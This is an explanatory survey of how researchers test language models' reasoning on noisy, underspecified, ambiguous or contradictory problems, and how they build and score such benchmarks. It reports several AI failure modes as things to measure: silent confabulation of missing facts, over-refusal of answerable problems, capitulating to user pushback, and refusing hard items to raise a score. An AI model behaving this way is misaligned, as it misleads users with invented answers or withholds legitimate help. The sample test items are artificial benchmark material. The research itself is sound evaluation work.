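# Testing how language models reason from noisy, incomplete or ill-structured inputs

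## Kinds of defective input and the right response to each

Researchers mostly test language models' reasoning on exam-style problems in mathematics, logic or science, where the text contains everything needed to reach the single correct answer. Ordinary users write less carefully. They misspell words, paste in irrelevant material, contradict themselves, or leave out a number the answer depends on. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who reports a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without giving the dog's weight. A model can only give a definite dose by making up a weight.

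Most of the tests concern multi-step reasoning, where the solver has to work out intermediate results before reaching the answer. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses school problems of two to seven steps, counting each sentence of the standard solution as one step. The steps a model writes out before its answer make up its chain of thought. Users can prompt one by showing the model a worked example or adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought unprompted because its developers trained it to, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct final answer. This method needs problems with checkable answers. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a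 model trained this way may keep producing confident solutions when the question no longer determines an answer.

Researchers first used unanswerable questions systematically in tests of reading comprehension. Earlier datasets contained a few, mostly by accident, according to *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021). For SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang introduced in *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions that a given paragraph seemed to answer but did not. One question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whaling. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act a little later. The best system they tried scored 66.3 out of 100 on SQuAD 2.0, where humans scored 89.5. It scored 85.8 on the older version, in which every question had an answer. In 2023 Shi and colleagues made 58,052 test items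 from 100 school mathematics problems by inserting an irrelevant sentence, which they varied from item to item. *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) includes, for every problem in its set, a version with a useless sentence and a version that lacks an essential one.

### When a problem has exactly one answer

A problem from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school word problems, can illustrate most of the distinctions in this section. James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres each, 3 times a week. How many metres does he run a week? He runs 3 × 3 = 9 sprints, which is 9 × 60 = 540 metres.

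Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, supply a formal test for whether such a problem is in order. Write P for the set of premises and Q for the question. Then

F(P, Q) = { A : P ⊢ A, and A resolves Q }

is the set of answers that the premises support, where ⊢ stands for "logically implies". A problem is well-posed if F(P, Q) has exactly one member. Now take one premise away. If F no longer has exactly one member, the problem lacks a premise that it needs, and it is underspecified. In the sprint problem F contains only 540. Without the 60 metres, the remaining premises imply no particular distance, and F is empty. (It is tempting to think of F as the set of distances that are still possible, which would make it infinite. The verdict is the same, since neither zero nor infinity is one.)

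Adding a statement that is consistent with the problem does not change the answer. Whatever logically follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added, so 540 stays in F. A second, different total could enter F only if the new statement contradicted the old ones.

That argument works only if P includes more than the printed sentences. Readers assume that a word problem describes everything relevant, so they assume James does no other running that week. If a new sentence adds a fourth sprint of 120 metres on one day, the total rises to 660 metres because that assumption no longer holds. P must also include general knowledge. For example, when Fan and colleagues generated formulas with undefined symbols, they did not treat well-known mathematical constants as undefined.

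### Altering, adding and removing

Testers can damage a well-posed problem by altering its surface, adding something or removing something. The table shows examples using the sprint problem. The first row is the clean twin, the undamaged version that testers give to the same model for comparison. The last two rows are related defects that are easy to confuse with a missing premise.

| Change | Wording | Right response |
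|---|---|---|
| None | James runs 3 sprints, 3 times a week, 60 metres each. How many metres does he run a week? | 540 |
| Typing errors | Jmaes runs 3 spirnts, 3 tiems a week, 60 metrse eahc. How mnay metres deos he run a wekk? | 540 |
| Distractor | James runs 3 sprints, 3 times a week, 60 metres each. His sister swims 400 metres every Saturday. How many metres does he run a week? | 540 |
| No sprint length, but a session total | James runs 3 sprints, 3 times a week, 180 metres per session. How many metres does he run a week? | 540 |
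| No sprint length | James runs 3 sprints, 3 times a week. How many metres does he run a week? | 9d metres, where d is the length of a sprint, or a question about that length |
| Ambiguity | James runs 3 sprints, 3 times a week, 60 metres each time. How many metres does he run a week? | 540 or 180, depending on the reading |
| Contradiction | James runs 3 sprints, 3 times a week, 60 metres each, 200 metres per session. How many metres does he run a week? | A warning about the conflict, with 540 and 600 as the candidates |

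Moosavi's slides, *From Framing to False Premises*, sort inputs differently, separating invariance, where the same meaning should get the same answer, from premise integrity, where a model should reject an invalid assumption. Sorting by the edit is practical because whoever made the edit knows which one it was. But the right response depends on what the edit did to F, not just on which edit was made.

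**Surface noise** covers changes to spelling, wording, order or layout that leave F as it was, so the right response is the answer to the clean twin. A typing error that turns "60" into "6" doesn't count, because it produces a different well-posed problem with the answer 54, and the slip can't be detected from the text. Rewording counts only if it preserves the logic, as in Moosavi's example of changing "Is A more than B?" to "Is B less than A?". A model whose conclusion changes between those two has what *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) calls a robustness problem, meaning inconsistent performance across minor variations. The survey lists changes of order and framing among the causes, along with irrelevant information.

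**Distractors** are added statements that don't affect the correct answer, so the right response is again the original answer. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) had a language model write long distracting documents, with instructions to keep the text plausible and on topic while leaving the correct answer exactly the same. A distractor may differ only slightly from a statement that changes the answer. In a problem from Li and colleagues' *GSM-Plus*, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day; she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, making $18. If she also feeds two eggs to her parrot but a neighbour replaces them, she still makes $18, so the added statement is a distractor. If the two eggs go into a hair mask instead, she makes $14, and a model that ignores the statement gets the answer wrong.

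Relevant and irrelevant information are easier to tell apart in formal logic. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) mixes a chain of four if-then rules with up to 128 rules about unrelated symbols. The conclusion still follows from the chain, however many unrelated rules are added.

### When something is gone

When an omitted fact follows from the rest of the input, the gap is recoverable and no premise is missing. The fourth row of the table omits the sprint length, but 180 metres per session and three sessions still give 540. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) likewise counts a value as known if the problem states it or a solver can derive it from the problem. The right response is to draw the inference and answer. Declining is over-refusal, just as it would be on the clean twin. Test builders can create recoverable gaps by accident. Fan and colleagues deleted one number at random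 from each of a set of GSM8K problems, and then needed people to check which were still solvable.

A model can get the correct total by multiplying 180 by 3, without working out that a sprint is 60 metres. Anyone who wants to know whether it recovered the omitted length therefore has to ask for it.

If the gap is not recoverable, no number is correct and several responses are defensible. Tong and colleagues distinguish five kinds of response and attach a score to each, which they use as a reward in training. In the sprint problem without its length they look like this:

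- The model asks how long each sprint is (1.0).
- The model gives a conditional answer, 9d metres, where d is the length of a sprint (0.6).
- The model abstains: it declines to give a definite answer because the information is insufficient (0.3).
- The model states an assumption, say 100 metres per sprint, and answers 900 (−0.3).
- The model answers 900, or 540, without mentioning that it supplied the length (−1.0).

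The last of these is confabulation, which papers also call hallucination or fabrication. A model that happens to guess 60 is still confabulating, because the input supports that total no better than a wrong one, even though it matches the clean twin's.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers reflect a preference, and parts of the order are debatable. Asking a question is best when someone is there to answer. In an unattended batch of a thousand problems, 9d is more useful, since the reader can put in the length later. The penalty for a stated assumption is also debatable. The reader can see and correct the assumption, so it is far less harmful than a silent guess, but people tend to remember the number rather than the assumption. A mild penalty seems, if anything, too lenient for the dog's medicine and a little harsh for James's training.

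Conditional answers are the hardest to compare across studies. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, as any response that refrains from directly answering, including caveats and partial answers. Fan and colleagues count a response as abstaining if it identifies the gap and then declines or asks for more. For two of their four datasets, however, they told the grading model to treat a formula with variables as an answer, which is a failure on an unanswerable problem. A response like 9d therefore earns a reward in one study but would count as a mistake on those two datasets.

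The stricter rule makes some sense, because one of the questions it covers is "What is the value of ln(a + b)?", and a model that replies "ln(a + b)" has added nothing. The reply 9d does add something, because it combines the two facts that the problem states. It also shows why "resolves Q" in the definition of F has to mean giving a definite value. If a formula were enough, 9d would be the only member of F, and the problem would count as complete.

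A useful question must also ask for the right information. Knowing James's age, for example, would not help. *QuestBench* formally defines which unknown value to request.

### Ambiguous, contradictory and false

Li, Kim and Wang distinguish underspecified problems from ambiguous ones by splitting the work into two stages. A reader first turns the words into variables and constraints, then solves for the unknown. Ambiguity arises in the first stage. For example, "60 metres each time" may refer to each sprint or each session, and each reading has one answer, 540 or 180 respectively. Underspecification arises in the second stage, when the reading is clear but the problem still can't be solved. For an ambiguous problem, a model can ask which reading the user meant or answer both, and it doesn't need a variable to stand for a missing value.

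The literature does not keep to this usage. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024) treats every ambiguous sentence as underspecified, because something outside the sentence has to settle its meaning. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) likewise classifies queries containing words with several meanings or referents as underspecified. *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (2024) has separate categories for missing and ambiguous key information, but counts both as unanswerable. A reported success rate on "underspecified" questions may therefore combine results from problems that call for different responses. The narrow sense is better for tests of reasoning, because they examine what follows from the premises once their meaning is fixed.

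A contradictory problem has too many premises. In classical logic, an inconsistent set of premises implies everything, so F contains every number and the problem again fails the test. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) creates such problems by adding an altered copy of a statement, so that a boy needs 2 more toys in one sentence and 10 more in the other. The right response to a contradiction is less settled than the right response to a distractor. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* accepts only "Indeterminate" as an answer. *FlowEdit* (2026) argues that such problems are usually "multiply solvable", because each consistent subset of the conditions gives its own answer, and proposes that models list all of these answers.

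An example from *MathDebugger* (2025) shows what that would involve. A rectangle is 10 metres long and 5 metres wide, its perimeter is 50 metres, and the question asks for its area. The length and width give an area of 50 square metres. The length and perimeter give a width of 15 and an area of 150, while the width and perimeter give a length of 20 and an area of 100. *MathDebugger* presents the problem as unsolvable, which is correct if the task is to give a single area. But listing all three areas would help someone who had mistyped a measurement, much as 9d helps someone who forgot one. A model should at least mention the conflict, because answering 50 without comment ignores the stated perimeter.

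Some premises are false but consistent with the rest of the text. One of Moosavi's examples is a question about which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's 125 kg freestyle at a particular Olympics. None did; the Iranian gold was in the 74 kg class. The right response is to reject the premise, which requires outside knowledge because checking the question for consistency would not reveal the error.

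### Why tests need both answerable and unanswerable problems

On a test where half the problems are well-posed and half lack a needed premise, a system can score 50% without checking whether any problem's premises are sufficient. A model that always answers and calculates perfectly gets only the well-posed half right, and a program that replies "there is not enough information" to every problem gets only the other half right.

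SQuAD 2.0 comes close to this balance, with 4,332 of its 8,862 test questions having no answer in the paragraph. Rajpurkar and colleagues report that a system that always abstains scores 48.9, so their best system's 66.3 was closer to that baseline than to the human score of 89.5. In *GSM-Plus*, only one of the eight variations of each problem removes a premise, so a model that never declined to answer could reach 87.5 per cent without detecting a missing premise.

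Recoverable gaps make the test harder for both policies and for an intermediate policy that a model might learn, which is to decline whenever a problem seems to be missing a number. A model following this policy would appear to check the premises on clean problems and on problems with a missing premise. But it would wrongly decline the version that gives 180 metres per session, which also omits the sprint length but still has the answer 540.

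## How to build test problems with a known correct response

Test builders usually start from a sound problem and damage it, because they then know both the original answer and what has changed. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose source problems, and check that each has exactly one answer and that the answer key gives it.
2. Make one change to each problem. With two changes, a tester can't tell which of them caused a failure.
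3. Check that the changed problem really calls for the response that the tester will count as correct.
4. Keep the clean twin, and put it through the same formatting as the damaged version.

### Checking the source

Some problems in published benchmarks are already broken. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, re-examined samples from fifteen benchmarks. They threw out 26 of 300 GSM8K problems as badly written, and 27 of 300 from SVAMP, a set of easier word problems. In one GSM8K problem, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and the owner then divides 40 more cows among "the twenty stalls". A question from another benchmark asks about a curve but leaves out its equations. The contradiction and the missing premise were both accidental, and a tester who used either problem as the clean twin of a deliberately flawed one would mark a model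 down for pointing out the fault.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, count 88 invalid problems among 997 from GSM8K, which is also about 9%. That isn't independent confirmation, since they took the labels from Vendrow's team. (The introductions of both papers give about 5%, which is hard to square with these counts.)

Both groups used models to decide which problems people should inspect. Vendrow and colleagues gave every question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They acknowledge that this misses any flawed question on which all the models agree with the answer key. This is a serious weakness for tests of missing premises, because a problem looks sound if every model fills its gap in the same conventional way. Truong and colleagues compared right and wrong answers across many models.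 Models that do well overall should also do better on each question, so a question that stronger models tend to get wrong may be flawed. On the benchmark where this method worked best, out of nine, experts found real flaws in 84% of the questions it flagged.

Faulty questions can change which model scores higher. *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues, 2026) audited three benchmarks of social reasoning. In SocialIQa, a set of questions about people's motives and reactions in short everyday scenes, annotators found faults in 576 of 1,954 questions. The largest group had inconsistent or ambiguous wording, including questions too vague to single out one of the three options. Removing the faulty questions raised GPT-4's score from 81% to 90% and that of o1, an early reasoning model, from 80% to 92%, which put o1 ahead. Problems generated by a program can also have wrong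 answers in the key. Mousavi and colleagues found 50 such errors in 600 questions from ToMi, which uses program-generated stories about characters' beliefs.

A sound problem can be a poor choice if the model saw it in training. A model that remembers 540 from the sprint problem gets the clean version right without any reasoning. If it then fails a scrambled version, its reasoning looks fragile, though it may never have been able to solve the problem. If it also answers 540 when the sprint length is missing, the tester can't tell whether it recalled the answer or guessed. Changing the names and numbers before applying the defect helps, as long as someone recalculates the answer.

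Rewriting the whole text also helps, but a rewrite can lose information. *CleanScore* (2026), which compares models' answers to published questions and to fresh rewrites, checks for this by counting the questions that at least two models answered correctly in the published form but wrongly in both rewrites. GSM8K had four such questions, with 3.4 expected by chance. ARC, another benchmark, had three, with 0.7 expected, which suggests that a few of the rewrites were harder than the originals or had lost information.

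### Changing only the surface

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scramble problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 fixed ways. For example, they reverse the letters of every word, alternate the words of two different problems, put "not not" in front of numbers and adjectives, or write the text into a grid that has to be read left to right and then right to left. The design follows four rules:

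- The change preserves the meaning: it adds no constraint, removes no premise and introduces no ambiguity.
- A program can reverse it. The researchers ran a script for each transformation to confirm that it recovers the original problem.
- A person can decode the text exactly with pen and paper.
- The prompt states the decoding rule in plain English and tells the model to decode first and then solve.

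If a script can restore the original text, the scrambling has removed no information, so the correct answer is certain. Telling the model the scrambling rule ensures that it can't fail merely because it didn't guess the rule. It also makes the test less like ordinary use, where typing errors come without a decoding rule. Ordinary typing errors also can't be reversed by a script, which can't determine from the word "form" alone whether the writer meant "from". For these errors, a tester has to compare the damaged text with a saved original and have a person confirm that the damaged text is still readable.

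Even simply reversing a problem's text can introduce errors. The AIME problems are in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics in which commands start with a backslash. The variable b may appear as `\(b\)`, which becomes `)\b(\` when reversed. Many programs read `\b` as a backspace. When one of them prints the reversed text, the b and the bracket before it disappear without an error message. The model then receives a problem with a missing premise, and the tester records its failure as sensitivity to layout.

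Golikov and colleagues prevent this by stripping out LaTeX comments, replacing line breaks with semicolons, and putting a space between a backslash and any of the six letters that could form a control character with it. They do the same to the clean twins so that the two versions differ only in the scrambling.

A tester should run such checks on the text the model actually receives. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes edits that silently failed to reach the scored prompt, because the code that displayed prompts and the code that scored them were in separate files. It proposes that fewer than 20% of edits should fail in this way. That limit seems lenient, because if a fifth of the items are unedited, a true 10-point fall in accuracy is measured as 8 points.

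Golikov and colleagues chose fixed rules partly because edits written by a language model vary from run to run and may be invalid. Invalid problem statements were also the fault that experts marked most often in *VeriMath* (2026), a system that writes Vietnamese school examination questions. Such a statement can be fluent but lack a necessary condition. A second model prompt checks each draft, but the paper does not treat passing that check as proof that the mathematics is right.

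However, fixed rules can't produce a believable distractor, and their deletions can be obvious. For example, deleting "60 metres" from "He runs 60 metres each sprint" leaves "He runs each sprint". A reasonable approach is to use a rule to choose what changes, use a model to smooth the wording, and then check the result.

### Removing a premise

Fan and colleagues made problems with missing premises in three ways. For 50 items, a program combined symbols into formulas with at least one undefined variable. These items need hardly any reading, but a symbol may have a conventional meaning the tester did not intend. For instance, Gemini 1.5 interpreted γ in one formula as the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577).

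Three hundred items based on SVAMP attach the question from one story to the body of another. In one, Paco eats some of his cookies, and the question is "How many pencils does she have?" A model can reject this question without doing any arithmetic, because the nouns don't match.

The remaining items lack one essential premise. Of these, 582 are the GSM8K problems with a number deleted, and 58 are harder competition problems that the researchers picked and edited by hand. Items with a missing premise are the most useful for testing reasoning, because the text is still coherent and the solver has to work out that something is missing. They are also the only kind of the three in which each item comes with a complete version of the same problem.

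To see which premises are essential, a tester can draw how the answer depends on them. For the sprint problem the graph looks like this:

```
3 sprints per session ---+
                         +--> 9 sprints a week ---+
3 sessions a week -------+                        +--> 540 metres a week
60 metres per sprint -----------------------------+
```

To make the problem underspecified, the test writer cuts the line from "60 metres per sprint" and deletes that fact from the text. The writer can confirm the result by finding two complete situations that fit every remaining sentence but give different answers. For example, James runs 450 metres a week if each sprint is 50 metres, and 900 if each is 100.

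Deleting a fact makes a problem unanswerable only if the solver can't get the answer another way. If the text also says that James runs 180 metres per session, the solver can still calculate the total. General knowledge can also supply the missing fact. If James ran three marathons a week, the problem would still have an answer without the distance, because a marathon has a standard length.

Ouyang (2025), in *TreeCut*, rules out second routes by building the graph first and the story afterwards. A program gives one food item a price and links each further item to exactly one earlier item by an equation. The result is a tree, in which a single path leads from the known price to the price in question. In the published example:

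- A burger costs $14.
- Three scrambled eggs cost $4 less than two burgers, so one egg costs $8.
- A BLT sandwich costs $13 less than three scrambled eggs, so it costs $11.

If the sentence that links eggs to burgers is deleted, the sandwich costs 3e − 13 dollars, where e is the unknown price of an egg. The sandwich would cost $8 if an egg cost $7, and $14 if an egg cost $9. Nobody has to check that such a problem is unsolvable, because removing any link on the only path to the answer guarantees it. The program can also produce endless new problems, so a model can't have memorised them.

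Ouyang can set how many items a problem mentions, how long the path is and where the cut falls, and these settings affect the results. Ouyang prompted models to reply "unknown" if the conditions were insufficient, yet on the longest paths GPT-4o gave a price for 61% of the unanswerable problems. It solved 84% of the answerable counterparts, so it could do most of the arithmetic. On a path of eight links, it failed more than 60% of the time when the cut was near the middle and less than half the time when the cut was close to either end. A tester who always removes the fact next to the question may therefore overestimate how well a model recognizes unanswerable problems.

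One group of failures shows how a test can depend on an unstated convention. Some of the problems name the same dish at two restaurants, and the reasoning model o3-mini often treated the two prices as equal. Ouyang found this in all 20 of the wrong answers sampled from the shortest problems. Ouyang rejects the assumption because it leads to a contradiction. In one problem, it implies that a lasagna costs $11 at one restaurant, while the text gives $6 at the other. The contradiction rules out the assumption for this problem, but a tester could avoid the argument by adding a sentence saying that each restaurant sets its own prices.

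### When a language model makes the cut

TreeCut's problems all sound alike. Tong and colleagues wanted more natural ones for their Missing-Premise Benchmark, so they used a language model for most of the construction. The benchmark has 274 items from mathematics, logic and everyday word problems. The model first splits a solvable problem into background, conditions and question, then writes out a solution as a graph showing which conditions each step uses. The pipeline picks a condition on the path to the answer, damages it, and has the model rewrite everything as a fluent problem. A model-based filter then discards the item if the original reasoning was wrong or the new version still has an answer.

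The paper's table of edits lists seven operations, but its text and results refer to six types. Some delete a number, a relationship or a qualifying phrase. Others replace an exact relationship with a vague one, substitute an irrelevant qualifier or an unrelated entity, or narrow a general condition until it no longer covers the case in question. In the published examples, some operations work more cleanly than others.

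Tong and colleagues made a seating puzzle unanswerable by removing information about who sits where. In the original, five girls sit in a row facing north. Rekha is between Shalini and Neetu, Pooja is immediately to the right of Neetu, and Shalini is immediately to the right of Neha, so Rekha is in the middle. The edited version says only that Rekha is sitting "with" Shalini and Neetu, and omits Pooja, Neha and both statements about who is to the right of whom. Changing "between" to "with" would have been enough, because the order could then also be Rekha, Neha, Shalini, Neetu, Pooja, which puts Shalini in the middle. Tong and colleagues describe their method as producing a single, well-defined gap, but this item has several.

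Narrowing a condition can make the correct response more debatable. The original problem defines [n] as the sum of the factors of n, for any positive integer, and asks for 11. The factors of 11 add up to 12, and those of 12 add up to 28. The edited version defines [n] only for n less than 10. Strictly speaking, [11] is now undefined. But most readers would assume the notation works the same way for 11, and "28, if the definition extends that far" seems a better reply than a refusal.

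The rewriting also makes the comparison with the clean twin harder to interpret, since the two versions now differ in wording and length as well as in the missing premise. One remedy would be to have the same model rewrite the clean problem without removing anything.

### Confirming that the answer is gone

Deleting a number from a problem doesn't always make it unanswerable. Another problem in the Missing-Premise Benchmark concerns a ten-question contest in which a correct answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2. Olivia answers every question and scores 29, so she got seven right. If a tester deletes only the penalty, and penalties must be whole numbers, two results are possible: seven right with a penalty of 2, or nine right with a penalty of 16. The problem is then underspecified by the strict definition, but a solver can reasonably dismiss a 16-point penalty as absurd and answer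 seven. Tong and colleagues removed both numbers, which makes a better item because other plausible scoring rules also fit. For example, Olivia would score 29 with three right answers if each right answer earned 12 points and each wrong one lost 1.

In some domains, a program can determine whether a problem is solvable. For number puzzles, *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) kept only those that an exhaustive search proved unsolvable. For mazes, a program blocked a junction shared by every route and then searched for any remaining route. The mathematics problems in the same dataset had no such solver, so a language model checked them.

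Tong and colleagues tested their model-based filter against human labels for 556 candidate items, and its decisions matched the labels on 93.0% of them. Of the items the filter accepted as unanswerable, 94.4% were unanswerable, and it accepted 91.4% of all the unanswerable items. These percentages fit an even split of 278 unanswerable and 278 other items, with 15 wrongly accepted and 24 wrongly rejected.

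The share of accepted items that are bad depends on how often the earlier stages succeed. If four in five candidates were truly unanswerable, fewer than 2% of accepted items would be bad. If only one in five were, nearly 20% would be bad. Three experts also reviewed the benchmark items, while the 120,000 training items from the same pipeline relied on the filter.

Problems with a recoverable gap need the opposite check, that the remaining text determines the omitted value without stating it. *ReverseMath* (2026) hides a number from a problem and asks for that number instead. A model then tries to solve the new problem and either answers it, reports that there is no unique answer, or reports that the text gives the hidden number away. A program accepts the item only if the model's answer matches the hidden number. In the version of the sprint problem that gives 180 metres per session, asking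 for the length of a sprint should produce 60. If the text still mentioned "his usual 60-metre sprints", the item would test reading rather than inference.

### Gaps that people leave by accident

Synthetic problems with correct answers may still differ from what users send. Tong and colleagues concede that theirs may not capture the messy, implicit ambiguity of real queries. Exam problems rarely include facts that the solution doesn't use, so deleting one tends to leave an obvious gap, such as a sprint with no distance given. The dog owner who asked about prednisone left out the dog's weight, but nothing in the question showed that it was missing, perhaps because the owner didn't realize the answer depended on it.

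*Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, gets closer to natural errors by reusing rejected submissions. Its organisers turned down some problems because they lacked an assumption, contradicted themselves or had more than one answer, and now use a selection of these to test whether models detect the flaws. The writers believed their problems were complete, so the gaps are real oversights. However, they all come from people writing formal mathematics, and a rejected problem has no clean version until someone repairs it, for example by asking the writer for the missing assumption. Test builders could also collect real users' questions that led to a request for more information, and use the users' replies to write the clean versions.

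## How to score the responses

A tester can score the clean and damaged versions of an input against the same answer key if the defect leaves the correct answer unchanged. When a premise is missing, the tester has to classify the model's reply by type.

### Counting the answers that change

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 clean problems and 80 of the damaged versions. The accuracy drop is 10 points. Because the problems come in pairs, the tester can also see which answers changed:

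| | Damaged version right | Damaged version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin right | 76 | 14 |
| Clean twin wrong | 4 | 6 |

Of the 100 pairs, 18 flip, 14 from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The drop is (14 − 4)/100, and the other 82 pairs don't affect it. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses the same calculation to compare two methods on one set of problems.

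Some flips happen by chance. If the damage made no difference, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The exact form of McNemar's test gives the probability that 18 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 4:

p = 2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) / 2^18 ≈ 0.03

On a 100-question test, a 10-point drop is much stronger evidence of a real effect if 10 answers become wrong and none become right (p ≈ 0.002) than if 20 become wrong and 10 become right (p ≈ 0.10). A tester should therefore publish both counts. If fewer than six answers change, p can't fall below 0.05, even if they all change in the same direction.

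On a small test, a large difference in scores can easily be due to chance. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) reports a gap of 14.3 points between two models on questions with incomplete context, with p = 0.39. Those figures would fit a test of 28 questions in which the higher-scoring model got 8 right that the other missed, and missed 4 that the other got right.

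Conversely, a paired odds ratio can make a tiny effect look large. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examines when models abandon an answer, or "flip", because the user pushes back. For one model, two kinds of pushback had flip rates less than a percentage point apart, but the paired odds ratio was 0.30. Among the questions where only one kind caused a flip, it was the same kind about three times in four. If both rates cover the same questions, fewer than 2% of those questions had a flip from only one kind.

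A p-value doesn't give the size of the drop, so the tester should also report a confidence interval. For the 100 pairs above, an approximate 95% interval runs from 2 to 18 points. If 18% of pairs flip, the tester would need about 560 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 5 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends working out the required number of questions in advance.

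Testing many kinds of damage also produces false positives. Golikov and colleagues applied 13 transformations and tested eight models, which allows 104 comparisons with the clean problems. If the transformations had no effect, about five comparisons would still have p-values below 0.05. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, corrects for this across all the comparisons, including any the user might not have planned to report.

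### Asking more than once

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If a model solves a problem 80% of the time, even two runs on the clean text will produce one right and one wrong answer 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

The tester samples several responses to the clean and damaged versions of each problem. Golikov and colleagues sampled 8 per problem from proprietary models and 16 from models with publicly available weights. The tester then subtracts the success rate on each damaged problem from the rate on its clean version and averages these differences over all the problems. Comparing two runs of the clean set in the same way shows how much variation to expect when the problems haven't changed.

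Eight responses to each of 100 problems are not 800 independent observations. In the extreme case, where a model either always or never solves each problem, the extra responses add no information, and a standard error based on 800 observations would be too small by a factor of 2.8. The same applies to eight misspelt versions of one problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

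### Refusals and unfinished responses

A model can fail to give the right answer without reasoning badly. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of Golikov and colleagues' scrambled prompts. Other responses hit the limit of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before reaching an answer, and the researchers counted these as failures.

In the example above, suppose the 10 failures on clean problems are all wrong answers, while the 20 on damaged ones are 9 wrong answers, 8 refusals and 3 unfinished responses. When the model gives a final answer, it is right about 90% of the time in both conditions (90 of 100, then 80 of 89). Someone trying to fix the problem would need to know that the damage made the model refuse or run on without finishing.

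It is better to calculate the main accuracy figure over all 100 responses, including refusals and unfinished ones, because a model could otherwise improve its score by refusing the hard problems. It also helps to report how many responses were right, wrong, refused and unfinished. Rerunning the unfinished ones with a higher output limit would show whether the model needed more space to finish or was repeating the same steps.

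### Abstention and detection

For underspecified problems, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, separate noticing the gap from acting on it. Imagine 100 underspecified problems and their 100 clean twins. On the underspecified problems, the model's chain of thought notes the gap 50 times. It abstains 25 times, 20 of them after noting the gap. It also declines 5 clean twins. The measures are:

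- **Abstention rate**, the share of underspecified problems on which the model abstains: 25%.
- **Over-refusal rate**, the share of clean twins that it declines: 5%.
- **Detection rate**, the share of underspecified problems on which the chain of thought notes the gap: 50%.
- **Abstention given detection**, the share of detected gaps that lead to abstention: 20/50, or 40%.

A low detection rate means the model often misses the problem. If detection is high but abstention given detection is low, the model usually detects the problem but still answers.

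Gu and colleagues define the last measure this way but report a shortcut, dividing the abstention rate by the detection rate. Here that would give 50% instead of 40%, because five abstentions didn't mention the gap. They justify the shortcut with an audit of 200 abstaining responses, all of which mentioned the missing condition. Anyone using the shortcut on another model would have to repeat the audit, particularly if training has taught the model to decline automatically.

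Detection is also easy to overstate. Chains of thought often contain passing doubts, and when Kirichenko and colleagues gave their judge the chain as well as the final answer, abstention precision fell. A detection rate on the clean twins would show how often a model doubts a sound problem. A model may also name the wrong gap, so *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds "reason accuracy", the share of unanswerable questions for which the model correctly explains why there is no answer.

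Kirichenko and colleagues use recall, which is the abstention rate, and precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision depends on the ratio of underspecified to clean problems in the test. A model that abstains on 80 of 100 underspecified problems and 10 of 100 clean ones has a precision of 89%. If the test had 1,000 clean problems and the model abstained at the same rates, it would abstain on 100 of them and its precision would fall to 44%. The over-refusal rate is 10% in both cases, so it is easier to compare across tests.

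Percentages can also have different denominators. One of Gu and colleagues' trained models answered 76.8% of well-posed questions and had a "correct rate" of 89.0%. If the figures are right, the correct rate must exclude the questions the model declined, so the model solved only about 68% of all the well-posed questions.

A tester can also score the problems in pairs, counting those in which the model solves the clean version and abstains on the underspecified one. A model that always answers or always declines scores zero. The count also excludes problems that the model declines in both forms, since it may have abstained only because the mathematics was too hard.

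### The five-category scale

A yes/no measure of abstention gives a conditional answer such as "9d metres", where d is the length of a sprint, either full marks or none. Tong and colleagues score their five kinds of response from 0 to 100 and average the results into what they call a Behavior Score. An invented batch of 100 responses would work out as follows:

| Response | Score | Responses | Points |
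|---|---|---|---|
| Silently invents the missing fact | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| States an assumption and answers | 25 | 10 | 250 |
| Abstains | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Gives a conditional answer | 75 | 6 | 450 |
| Asks for the missing fact | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| **Average** | **21** | **100** | **2,100** |

A model that asked 21 times and silently invented a value 79 times would also score 21, as would one that abstained 42 times and invented a value 58 times. The counts in each category are more informative than the average.

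The spacing between the scores is also a choice. Tong and colleagues' training rewards for the same five responses run from −1 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 100, those rewards would be 0, 35, 65, 80 and 100, so abstaining scores 65 in training and 50 in the test.

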